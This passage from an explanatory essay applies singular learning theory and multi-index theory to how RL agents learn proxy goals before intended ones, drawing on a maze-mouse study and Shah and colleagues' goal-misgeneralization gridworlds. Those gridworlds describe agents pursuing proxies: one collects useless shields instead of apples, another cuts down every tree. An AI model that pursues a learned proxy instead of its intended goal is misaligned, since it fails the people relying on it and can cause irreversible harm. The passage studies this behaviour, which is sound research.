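Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with **singular learning theory**, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

The theory measures the complexity of a solution with the **local learning coefficient**, λ. This coefficient depends on the set of nearby parameter settings whose regret is within a small amount, s, of the trained network's. As s shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly like s^λ. If the regret rises as w², where w is the distance that one parameter has moved, the set's width is proportional to √s, so λ = ½. If the regret rises as w⁴, λ = ¼. A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ. A solution with a small λ is considered simple because many nearby settings work almost equally well.

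Now imagine an ideal learner that starts with some weight on every parameter setting. After n episodes, it multiplies the weight on each setting by e^(−n × regret). Around a solution with regret G, the settings that keep most of their weight are those with regret within about 1/n of G. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), so the total weight on the solution is about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

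nG + λ log n

and the learner favours the solution for which this is smallest. The first term penalises regret and the second penalises complexity. The first grows faster, so a simple policy with higher regret can win at first and lose later. If the simple policy's regret is higher by δG and its coefficient is lower by δλ, the two policies tie at a critical number of episodes n*:

n*/log n* = δλ/δG

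For δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100:

| Episodes | Penalty for extra regret, n × 0.01 | Penalty for extra complexity, 10 × log n | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Complex |

If the simple policy loses return only on distinguishing levels, δG is proportional to ρ. Reducing ρ tenfold then reduces δG to 0.001 and raises n* to about 117,000 episodes, 13 times as many. The gradient calculation for classifiers gives a similar factor, about 9, when ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The formula also resembles the description-length theory, except that the penalty for complexity grows with log n instead of staying fixed.

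The theory predicts that λ rises whenever regret drops. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 networks trained at ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The averages were 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with a steep rise at each transition. During the third stage, the estimates drifted down while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the network's representation of the policy was apparently still getting simpler.

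These estimates need some caution. The researchers randomly varied the weights around their trained values and recorded the average increase in regret, multiplied by 1,000. An estimate of 329 therefore means that regret rose by 0.33, when the return can't exceed 1. That is a large drop in performance for weights that are supposed to stay close to their trained values. A policy that already has high regret also has less room to get worse, so some of the rise in λ may reflect the fall in regret. The researchers ruled out a straight-line relationship between the two, but a looser one would also cause this problem.

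The predicted transition also comes far too early, if we take n* literally. Between the second and third stages, δλ is about 203. At ρ = 0.6, a second-stage mouse never reaches the cheese in about 42% of levels, which puts δG at roughly 0.37. The formula then gives an n* of about 4,600 episodes. A single gradient step uses 9,600 episodes, and the mouse in their main example was still in the second stage after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes.

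Elliott and colleagues claim to make only qualitative predictions, and they leave open how the ideal learner relates to gradient descent. Their formula for the intermediate stages also depends on a mathematical condition that they proved only for the best policies. The theory correctly predicts the order of the stages here, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how long a proxy goal will last.

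### How far multi-index theory applies to agents

Multi-index theory plausibly explains the same order. The first stage needs no input, while the third is a function of higher degree because it must compare the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The minimum-degree bias would favour the same sequence. However, none of the multi-index theorems described earlier covers policy gradients, and two differences between agents and classifiers limit what the theorems can predict.

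One difference is how strongly a mistake pushes on the weights. We can turn the running example into a one-step game where the agent sees x, answers +1 or −1, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer equals the label. If it answers +1 with probability φ(f(x)), its expected reward is φ(margin). The push from each example is the slope of this function, φ(margin) × φ(−margin), compared with φ(−margin) under the logistic loss.

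The logistic loss and the policy gradient differ most on examples that the network gets confidently wrong. These examples still produce large updates under the logistic loss but very small ones under the policy gradient, because the agent almost never tries the right answer and so almost never gets the reward for it.

Suppose the network's output is kx₃ and ρ = 0.1. The last two columns are for neurons with no weight on x₃, relative to the push at k = 0:

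| k | Net push on the proxy's strength, logistic | Net push on the proxy's strength, policy gradient | Push toward the XOR, logistic | Push toward the XOR, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0 | +0.07 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | −0.09 | +0.005 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Without a bonus for acting unpredictably, the agent's proxy never stops growing, whereas a classifier's stops at k = 2.2, so the agent's push toward the intended feature keeps shrinking. Agents usually get a small bonus of this kind, which limits k, but in this game a bonus weight of 0.01 sets the limit at k = 80, far too high to help. By this calculation, both slowdown and persistence should be worse for agents than for classifiers.

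It also suggests why regret-based training works. The net push on the proxy is proportional to 1 − 2ρ, so the proxy starts to shrink if the adversary chooses distinguishing levels more than half the time. The logistic loss automatically gives extra weight to the minority group, whereas for an agent that weight has to come from the choice of levels.

A one-step game can't be the full explanation, because placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun. One likely reason is that an agent running to the right collects more than half of the randomly placed coins by accident, so it gets rewards tied to the coin without trying anything new. The second-stage mouse doesn't reach the cheese by accident when the cheese is below it or to its right.

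The other difference is that an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from. Online SGD draws every example from the same distribution, whatever the network has learned so far. Shah and colleagues, in their paper on goal misgeneralization, describe two gridworlds where the distribution depends on what the agent has learned. In one, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. During training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often created an unfamiliar situation by destroying all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had already experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved correctly.

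In the other gridworld, the agent gets a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously and the world never resets. At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. It learned the simpler goal, chopping as fast as possible, first and cut down every tree in most copies of the world. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually to chop freely only when at least seven were standing.

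Here the agent learned the proxy goal first, and pursuing it produced the evidence against it, since the agent could learn the consequences of overcutting only by running out of trees. The agent could learn from that evidence because a new tree still grew occasionally after it had cut down all the others. In other runs, the researchers set that regrowth rate to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and no reward remained from which it could learn anything else.
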